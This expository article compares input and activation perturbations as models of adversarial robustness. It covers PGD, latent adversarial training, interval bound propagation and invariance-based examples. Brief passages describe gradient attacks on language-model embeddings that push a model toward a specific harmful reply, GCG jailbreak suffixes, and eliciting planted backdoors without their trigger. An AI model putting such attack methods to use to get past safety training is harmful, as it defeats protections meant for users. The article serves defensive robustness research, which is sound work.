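# Input perturbations and activation perturbations as models of adversarial robustness in neural networks

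## What is being perturbed, and what does "worst case" mean?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made one from every image they tried, for every image classifier they studied, with changes that are hard to see.

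A network is adversarially robust if no change from an agreed set makes it fail. Robustness therefore depends on the worst change in the set, which is hard to find, so researchers often alter the activations at an internal layer instead of the input and treat the result as evidence about changes to the input. This substitution goes back to the first work on image classifiers, and several groups now use it on large language models. It is valid only under certain conditions, and its users do not always mean the same thing by it.

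### Two maximisation problems

Pick a layer and cut the network in two there. The encoder $h$ maps an input $x$ to the activations $h(x)$ at that layer, and the head $g$ maps those activations to the output, so the whole network computes $g(h(x))$. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer $y$. An adversary who changes the input has to solve

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\, y\big),$$

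and an adversary who changes the activations has to solve

$$\max_{\eta \in T} \; L\big(g(h(x)+\eta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is an input perturbation and $\eta$ an activation perturbation. The perturbation sets $S$ and $T$ contain all the changes that each adversary may make. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) presents the two problems side by side in nearly this form.

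The two models differ only in where the perturbation is added. An input perturbation passes through the encoder $h$, so the resulting activation at the chosen layer is always one that $h$ can compute from an input. An activation perturbation is added after the encoder, so $h(x)+\eta$ may lie outside the reachable set, which is the set of activations that the allowed inputs produce.

Both perturbation sets are usually balls. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every perturbation whose norm, a measure of its size, is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the perturbation's largest absolute entry, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. For images, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 lets the adversary shift every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial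 Attacks*, justify such balls as a rough measure of which images look alike to a person.

Nothing comparable fixes the radius inside a network. Suppose we double every output of $h$ and have $g$ halve these values before doing anything else. The network still computes the same function, and every input attack works exactly as well as before, but an activation perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$ now has only half its former effect. Robustness to activation perturbations at a given $\varepsilon$ therefore depends partly on the scale of the layer's activations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained networks with perturbations to hidden layers whose activations had no upper limit. The activations grew very large, which made the perturbations small by comparison. Casper and colleagues faced a related difficulty because neurons within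 one layer can have quite different ranges. They tried a norm that corrects for this and saw no clear difference in their results. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the attack away from irrelevant regions.

The two adversaries also need different access. A user who types into a chatbot controls only $\delta$, while adding $\eta$ requires control over the computation itself. Casper and colleagues state that their threat model does not include an attacker with access to the hidden layers. They use $\eta$ for training, and it is useful only if it helps the model withstand adversarial inputs.

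### How an attack looks for the worst case

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within a ball, so in practice nobody solves either problem exactly. An attack climbs instead. The cheapest version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

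$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. Whenever a step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues start projected gradient descent from a random point in the ball, and sometimes repeat it from several. The same procedure works for activation perturbations, with $h(x)$ in place of $x$ and the gradient taken at the chosen layer.

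An attack of this kind can prove that a network fails, but not that it is safe. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps, all within the same ball. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues offer evidence that PGD comes close to the limit of what gradient-based attacks can find. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss may exist and that this search would miss them.

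Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

and each training step first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on the data in question. With an approximate maximum, much depends on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large $\varepsilon$, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and show no robustness at all to PGD. Robustness to one way of choosing perturbations need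 not carry over to another, even when both draw on the same ball.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the outer minimisation and replaces $\delta$ with $\eta$ in the inner problem. The idea is about as old as adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues reported that training on adversarial examples brought a small digit classifier's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They got this result only when they generated examples for the outputs of each layer, and the examples for higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues used other kinds of hidden unit and usually got better results by perturbing only the input. Both comparisons measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't show how perturbing hidden layers affects robustness.

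### Worst-case and random perturbations

"Robust to perturbations" can also mean robust to noise, which is a far weaker property than robustness to the worst case. Suppose a model computes a linear score $w\cdot x$, where the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$. The worst perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ moves every entry of $x$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If each entry moves by $\varepsilon$ up or down at random, the expected change is zero. The contributions mostly cancel, so the typical change is only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. The worst case is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 entries).

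Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for nonlinear classifiers. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the label, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They also consider an intermediate adversary, who can choose the worst perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. That perturbation must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one, so an adversary restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long.

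Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on images of digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial changes. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, networks trained with random pixel noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of one-step adversarial examples, about the same as with no such training.

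*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks are markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. Their arithmetic still shows how small changes add up in many dimensions, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail where they do.

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measured the gap between the two extremes. He first drew up to 700,000 random perturbations of fixed size for each image and counted the image as a failure if any of them changed its label. The failure rate stayed well below that of adversarial attacks except at large $\varepsilon$. He then took the direction $v$ that an attack had found and sampled noise biased toward it, drawing from a Gaussian with mean $\kappa v$ and rescaling the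 result to the size of the attack. At $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary noise, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches the attack. He proposes $\kappa = D^{1/4}$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions, as a reference point for noise that is only mildly biased. This gives $\kappa \approx 19$ for ImageNet photographs. The table gives his results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

| Attack and perturbation set | Attack success rate | Error rate under noise with κ ≈ 19 | κ needed for a 25% error rate |
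|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| One-step gradient sign, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| PGD, 20 steps, $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |
| One-step gradient sign, $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |

PGD fools the network on every image, but random noise biased toward the direction PGD finds almost never does. Rossolini's formula gives an expected cosine with the attack direction of about 0.39 at $\kappa=165$, compared with 0.05 at the reference point. The weaker one-step attack succeeds less often but finds broader regions of failure. The $\ell_\infty$ rows probably overstate the gap somewhat, because rescaling a Gaussian vector until its largest entry equals $\varepsilon$ leaves most of its entries far below $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ rows don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

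All this also applies inside a network. Tolerating random noise in the activations is much easier than withstanding the worst $\eta$ of the same norm, so Casper and colleagues use training on random activation perturbations as a control for LAT. Below, "perturbation" means a worst-case perturbation, or an attack's approximation to one, unless the text calls it random.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

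A language model's prompt is harder to perturb than an image because it is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. A common perturbation set for prompts is the set of all suffixes of a given length that an adversary might append. Finding the best suffix is a combinatorial problem, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Gradients do not pass through the step that turns text into tokens, so they can at best suggest which substitutions to try. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack of this type, must run the model on many candidate prompts to find which ones work.

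Inside the model, however, each token $v_i$ becomes an embedding $E(v_i)$, a vector of real numbers that can be changed by any amount. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the set of suffixes with a ball around each token's embedding. The model processes $E(v_1)+\eta_1, \dots, E(v_n)+\eta_n$, with the norm of each $\eta_i$ at most $\varepsilon$, and the attack follows the gradient as it would for an image. This is an embedding perturbation, which is an activation perturbation with the embedding table as the encoder. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, whereas the goal above was to make the correct reply least likely. The perturbed vectors generally don't match any token, so no text reproduces them exactly.

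Perturbations can also be applied at deeper layers. The usual description of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on that paper, sets out the equations. Each token position carries a vector $x$ that begins as the token's embedding. An attention layer computes something from the vectors and adds it, giving $x + a(x)$. An MLP layer then does the same to the result, and so on to the end of the network. This running sum is called the residual stream. If the cut falls partway through the stream, $h(x)$ is one vector per token position, and $\eta$ adds a vector to each. Activation steering uses the same access for a different purpose, adding a chosen vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour.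 A ball treats all directions in the stream alike, even though the model uses them differently. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers pass certain features to later layers through low-rank subspaces, meaning along a few of the many directions available.

Researchers perturb embeddings or hidden layers instead of text for three reasons. First, it takes less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model for each adversarial example in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. Their embedding attack needs 10 of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total. They put the reduction over a whole training run at 299 times, though part of that comes from shorter runs with smaller batches. Second, text is discrete, so a search can follow gradients through embeddings or hidden layers but not through text. Third,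 the input that triggers a failure may be unknown. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, and Casper and colleagues hypothesise that perturbing hidden layers can elicit such failures without the trigger.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who proposes activation perturbations as a stand-in for input perturbations may be relying on any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

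The strongest claim is a guarantee: if no $\eta$ in $T$ makes the network fail, then no $\delta$ in $S$ does. This is a mathematical claim about one fixed network, and whether it holds depends on how $S$, $T$ and the encoder are related. Using it also requires a proven upper bound on the inner maximum, which a PGD run that finds no harmful $\eta$ does not provide. The converse need not hold, since a network may withstand every $\delta$ in $S$ but fail under some $\eta$ that no input can produce.

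A more modest claim is that adversarial training on activations makes attacks on inputs succeed less often. This can be true even if no proof guarantees it, and only experiments can settle it. Xhonneux and colleagues make this claim for five language models trained on embedding perturbations and then attacked with text, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

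The claim about prediction is that models more vulnerable to activation attacks are also more vulnerable to input attacks. If so, a test that takes less compute could replace one that takes more, or at least rank models in the same order. This claim could be false even if training on activations helped every model, because the remaining differences between models might have other causes. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, across versions of a single model, Gemma. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what the standard test gives for a correlation of that size with only four data points.

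## When do the two worst cases agree?

Mathematics alone can settle when robustness to activation perturbations guarantees robustness to input perturbations. Fix an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and write

$$R=\{\,h(x+\delta):\delta\in S\,\},\qquad A=\{\,h(x)+\eta:\eta\in T\,\}.$$

$R$ is the reachable set for this input, and $A$ is the set of activations that an activation perturbation can produce. Because the output depends only on the activation entering the head, the worst case is the largest loss over $R$ for input perturbations and over $A$ for activation perturbations.

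If $A$ contains all of $R$, the activation worst case is at least as high as the input worst case, so it may overstate the risk. If $A$ is only a part of $R$, the activation worst case is at most as high as the input worst case, so it may understate the risk. A ball around $h(x)$ usually leaves out some reachable activations and includes some unreachable ones, so it overstates the risk for some heads and understates it for others.

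The two worst cases are equal for every possible head only if $A=R$. If $A$ contains an activation $a$ that no allowed input produces, we can build a head whose loss is high in a tiny region around $a$ and zero everywhere else. This head fails under an activation perturbation but under no input perturbation. The same construction works if $R$ contains a point that $A$ lacks. For a particular head, the two worst cases can still be equal when $A \neq R$, for example if the highest loss over both sets occurs at a point they share. But adversarial training changes the head at every step, and usually the encoder and $R$ as well, so a choice of $A$ that gives the right value at one step may give a wrong one later.

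### Small perturbations and the encoder's Jacobian

For small perturbations we can calculate how far a ball is from $R$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the encoder at $x$, the matrix of derivatives of each activation with respect to each input. A small input perturbation $\delta$ then moves the activation by about $J\delta$. Let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The loss rises by about $v\cdot J\delta = (J^\top v)\cdot\delta$, and the best $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ points along $J^\top v$. An activation perturbation raises the loss by about $v\cdot\eta$, and the best $\eta$ of length $\rho$ points along $v$. With $\ell_2$ balls on both sides, the two worst-case increases are therefore

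$$\varepsilon\,\lVert J^\top v\rVert_2 \quad\text{(input)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\,\lVert v\rVert_2 \quad\text{(activation)}.$$

For a given $v$ we can always choose $\rho$ to make these equal. For one $\rho$ to work with every $v$, we need $\lVert J^\top v\rVert_2=(\rho/\varepsilon)\lVert v\rVert_2$ for all $v$, which means

$$JJ^\top=(\rho/\varepsilon)^2\,I.$$

In words, input perturbations must be able to move the activation equally far in every direction. This is impossible when the layer has more dimensions than the input. With $n$ inputs and $m>n$ activations, $JJ^\top$ is an $m\times m$ matrix of rank at most $n$, so some nonzero vectors $v$ satisfy $J^\top v=0$. If the loss gradient is such a $v$, no input perturbation changes the loss to first order, while the worst activation perturbation raises it by $\rho\lVert v\rVert_2$. Early layers are often wider than the input. The first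 layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 activations, so there are at least 652,288 independent directions in which small input changes cannot move the activations.

The condition is hard to meet even when the dimensions are equal. For example, the encoder $h(x)=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.1)\,x$ doubles one input coordinate and divides the other by ten. With $\varepsilon=1$, the reachable set is an ellipse that extends 2 units from its center along one axis and 0.1 along the other. The table compares the worst-case increase in loss for three activation balls with the worst-case increase from input perturbations.

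| Radius of the activation ball | $v=(1,0)$, where inputs achieve 2 | $v=(0,1)$, where inputs achieve 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (covers $R$) | 2, correct | 2, too high by a factor of 20 |
| 1 | 1, too low by a factor of 2 | 1, too high by a factor of 10 |
| 0.1 (fits inside $R$) | 0.1, too low by a factor of 20 | 0.1, correct |

Two heads can rank in opposite orders of vulnerability under activation and input perturbations, and no choice of radius can fix this. On this encoder, a head with loss gradient $(0,1)$ looks twice as vulnerable as one with gradient $(0.5,0)$ under activation perturbations of any radius. Under input perturbations, the first head's loss rises by only 0.1, while the second's rises by 1. Training could go wrong in the same way, since a step that changed the gradient from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0)$ would halve the activation worst case and make the input worst case ten times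 larger.

An ellipse with the right proportions would remove the error, since to first order $R$ is the set of all $J\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$. But computing $J$ for every input and keeping only the activations in that ellipse is more or less the same as perturbing the input.

### One component and several

Exact agreement occurs when the layer has a single number. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) proves this for principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data. PCA turns each data point $x$ into $k$ numbers $B^\top x$ and then reconstructs the point as $AB^\top x$, where $A$ is here a matrix with orthonormal columns. The loss is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. An adversary can alter either the data point that goes into the compression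 or the $k$ compressed numbers.

With $k=1$ the matrices reduce to vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the result is

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_p\le\delta}\big\lVert x-\alpha\beta^\top(x+\Delta x)\big\rVert_2^2\;=\;\max_{|r|\le\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q}\big\lVert x-\alpha(\beta^\top x+r)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The input adversary affects the loss only through the number $r=\beta^\top\Delta x$. By Hölder's inequality, the reachable values of $r$ are exactly the interval $[-\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q,\ \delta\lVert\beta\rVert_q]$, which is a one-dimensional ball. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the half-width is $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, the same quantity as the worst-case change $\varepsilon mn$ in the linear score above.

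With several components the equality fails, because one $\Delta x$ changes all $k$ compressed numbers together. Vävinggren and colleagues let the latent adversary change each number independently within its own interval, so the possible changes form a box. Suppose $\beta_1=(1,1)$ and $\beta_2=(1,-1)$, and the input adversary can change each of two inputs by at most 1. The compressed numbers then change by $r_1=\Delta_1+\Delta_2$ and $r_2=\Delta_1-\Delta_2$. Either can change by 2, but $|r_1|+|r_2|$ never exceeds 2, so the input adversary can reach only a diamond with half the area of the box. If the reconstruction is otherwise perfect, the loss is $r_1^2+r_2^2$, which reaches 4 on the diamond and 8 at the corners of the box.

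Vävinggren and colleagues chose the box because it preserves a property of ordinary PCA: the leading components stay the same when we ask for more of them. Independent intervals keep this property, whereas an input adversary would link the components. The researchers also want sparse components, with few nonzero weights, rather than protection from an attacker, so they can accept an overstated worst case. The overstatement is a flaw for anyone studying input perturbations, although it errs on the safe side.

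### A radius that is large enough

If a guarantee matters more than accuracy, we can choose an activation ball large enough to cover $R$, the set of activations that input perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can reach. A radius of $K\varepsilon$ is enough if the encoder has Lipschitz constant $K$, meaning that the distance between two activations is at most $K$ times the distance between their inputs.

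Exact Lipschitz constants of deep networks are hard to compute, so the usual upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derive such a bound for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The norm $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$ of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Changing each input entry by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each entry of the first layer's output by at most $\varepsilon\lVert W^1\rVert_\infty$, the second's by at most $\varepsilon\lVert W^1\rVert_\infty\lVert W^2\rVert_\infty$, and so on. The bound holds for activation functions that don't amplify differences, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

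The product of the layers' constants is a loose bound because consecutive layers often stretch different directions most. For example, if the encoder $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.1)$ is followed by $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,2)$, together they multiply both inputs by 0.2, so $R$ is a ball of radius $0.2\varepsilon$ and the two worst cases agree exactly. The product of the constants is 4, which is 20 times too large. With five such pairs in a row, it is too large by a factor of 3.2 million. Interval and convex covering sets can follow the shape of $R$ more closely.

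Kernel machines show what a safe radius can achieve under favourable conditions. A kernel machine computes a weighted sum of similarities between its input and stored training examples. This is equivalent to a fixed encoder $\phi$, which maps the input into a space with possibly infinitely many dimensions, followed by a linear head $f$. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, perturb $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$ and prove that the worst case over a feature ball of radius $\delta$ is at least the worst case over all inputs whose features lie in that ball. For squared error it also has an exact formula:

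$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le\delta}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\lVert f\rVert\big)^2.$$

The formula gives the inner maximum exactly, so a low value proves robustness. The corresponding problem over inputs is generally intractable. Training also leaves $\phi$ unchanged, so it cannot make the perturbation relatively smaller by enlarging the activations.

For the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, the safe radius follows from

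$$\lVert\phi(x+\Delta x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2=2-2\exp(-\gamma\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2).$$

With $\gamma=1$, input changes of length up to 0.1 need a feature ball of radius 0.141. (Ribeiro and colleagues' table of safe input radii has $\delta$ where this equation gives $\delta^2$, which makes the stated input ball too large when $\delta$ is below 1.) The encoder stretches all small input changes equally, but the ball is not tight, because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions and the input does not. If $f$ is a single Gaussian bump of height 1, the feature ball allows $f(x)$ to change by 0.141 everywhere. At the top of the bump, an input change of length 0.1 lowers the value by only 0.010, so the ball overstates the change 14-fold. On the steepest part of the slope, with the same encoder, head and radius, the input change can shift the value by 0.085, so the ball overstates it only 1.7-fold.

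An earlier theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) links input and feature perturbations for any kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) relies on this theorem. The formula also resembles kernel ridge regression, an ordinary training method that penalises $\lVert f\rVert^2$, so we might expect ordinary kernel machines to resist small input changes to some extent. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel machines and found that they did better than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points of accuracy in tasks with several classes. They suggest that a flatter loss may be responsible, but have not proven it.

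### What happens at deeper layers

In a deep network, $J$ is a product of one matrix per layer and varies with the input, so a fixed activation radius can correspond to a large input change for one image and a tiny one for another, as with the two places on the Gaussian bump. The first-order comparison also becomes less reliable as more nonlinear layers precede the cut.

If we cut before the first layer, $h$ is the identity, so the two maximisation problems are the same. If we cut after the last layer, the activations are the logits, and the network picks the label with the highest one. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\rho$ can then change the label only if the top two logits differ by at most $\sqrt2\rho$. This attack is trivial to solve, but it measures only the gap between the top two logits on the unaltered input, because every layer that might amplify a small input change comes before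 the cut. As the cut moves deeper, the attack usually takes less compute, and the relation between $\rho$ and an input change depends more on the encoder.

In language models the input is discrete, so $R$ is a finite set of points and the Jacobian comparison doesn't apply. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) measured how close these points are to each other. It sampled 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia text, web pages and code, and compared the last-token states for all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion in total. The table gives the smallest distance found.

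| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

In Llama, a radius of 0.1 is a hundred times the smallest gap between sampled prompts' states at the first layer, but less than the smallest gap at the middle layer. A middle-layer ball of that radius around any sampled prompt's state would therefore contain no other sampled prompt's state. Robustness over that ball would guarantee nothing about the other prompts, although training on it might still help. The distances are not normalized, so they may grow with depth partly because the vectors get longer. An adversary's prompts may also be closer together than randomly sampled ones.

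### When the encoder merges two inputs

A layer with fewer dimensions than the input can satisfy the Jacobian condition, but it has to discard some input directions. This is harmless as long as those directions don't matter for the task.

Suppose an allowed change to the input $x$ produces an image $x'$ with a different correct answer but the same activation. The head gives both images the same output, so it is wrong on at least one of them. If it is right on $x$, no activation perturbation around $h(x)$ exposes the error on $x'$, because $x'$ corresponds to $\eta=0$, where the loss is low. A covering set doesn't help, because both maximisation problems keep the answer $y$ fixed. A guarantee from activations to inputs therefore assumes that every allowed change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. The error can also go undetected when $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$ but the head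 gives the same output for both. An activation attack may then try $h(x')$ itself, but the unchanged output will look like a sign of robustness.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called such an $x'$ an invariance-based adversarial example and built a network that makes these examples easy to find. The network has as many outputs as inputs and is invertible, so they could run it backwards from any output to an image. Only the first outputs, one per class, serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image (say, a cat) with the ignored outputs of another (say, a dog) and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the dog, yet the network gave it exactly the cat's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was a competitive classifier, with an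 error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, though their logits matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be an ordinary adversarial example for a different starting image. It differs from the cat by a large change that the network does not respond to, but it may differ from a picture of a dog by only a small change that flips the label. So an activation perturbation around the dog's activation might expose the error even though none around the cat's activation can.

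They blamed the standard cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find features that predict the label but not to use all of them. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the class, and removed it from the test images. A ResNet classified every training digit correctly but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. As a remedy, they trained an extra classifier to predict the class from the ignored outputs, and trained the main network to prevent that prediction from succeeding. This reduced their invertible network's test error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

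Adversarial training can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained that if the ball around an image is large enough to contain an image of another class, a network that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it. They also tested this explanation with people.

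"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" attacked a digit classifier that had a certificate of robustness. The certificate guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, the classifier would still give the correct label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this limit, the researchers altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, then asked 40 people to label samples. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically correct, but a limit of 0.4 allows an adversary to turn one digit into another. Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often. The human-labelled experiments used only digits because networks had not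 become robust to such large changes on any other images.

The same conflict can arise inside a network. If the ball around $h(x)$ contains $h(x')$, and $x'$ has a different correct answer, latent adversarial training pushes the head towards the wrong answer for $x'$. A safe but loose Lipschitz radius makes this more likely, so it may cause real errors as well as a pessimistic estimate.

However, Tramèr and colleagues measured the final decision, not the hidden layers. They cite work by Engstrom and others, who found it hard to find differently labelled images with nearly equal logits for adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training may therefore keep activations further apart even while it makes the final decision too rigid.

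Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, extended the search to ordinary image classifiers, including transformers. Their algorithm moves a source image towards a target image of another class. At each step it removes the part of the movement that lies along the loss gradient, then makes a small correction to keep confidence in the source class high. One run turned a goose into what people see as a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 classified it as a goose with high confidence throughout. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though traces of the source image sometimes remained visible. The algorithm holds only the source-class confidence steady, so it doesn't show that the hidden activations of the two images coincide.

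Defences against this kind of error need correct labels for the altered images, and an algorithm cannot always supply them. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) compares training on labels from the algorithm that made the images with training on labels from ten people, who labelled 500 altered digits.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that exact merging almost never happens in language models that generate text from left to right. If training starts from random weights and uses ordinary gradient descent, any two different prompts produce different states at the last token with probability one. A designer can still force two prompts to share a state, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them, but a search of more than 343 billion prompt pairs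 per model found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. Neither result sets a minimum distance between the states of two prompts, so a harmful request and a harmless one can still lie within the same activation ball.

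## Can a set of activation perturbations cover every allowed input?

A set of activation perturbations can cover every allowed input by containing every activation those inputs can produce. For an image classifier, computing such a set can take as little as two runs of the network per image. Keeping the set small is harder, but it matters because if the network fails at an activation in the set that no allowed input produces, the proof fails even when the network is robust.

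A proof is worth some effort because attacks can miss failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a digit classifier tested on an image of an eight, with changes of up to 0.1 allowed per pixel. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no change that caused an error, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the eight as a two.

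### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues compute covering sets by interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each activation could take. Together the intervals form a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball around an image $x$, the first box is the ball itself, so $\mu=x$ and every half-width is $\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns this into a new box with

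$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all its minus signs removed. The absolute values appear for the same reason as in the worst case for a linear score. ReLU and other increasing activation functions are simpler still: we apply the function to the two ends of each interval.

At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each logit. We take the lowest value for the correct class and the highest value for every other class. If the correct class still has the largest logit, no allowed change to the image can change the predicted label. IBP computes the bounds after any given layer using only the box of intervals at that layer, so the certificate also proves that the label stays the same under every activation perturbation that keeps the activations inside that box.

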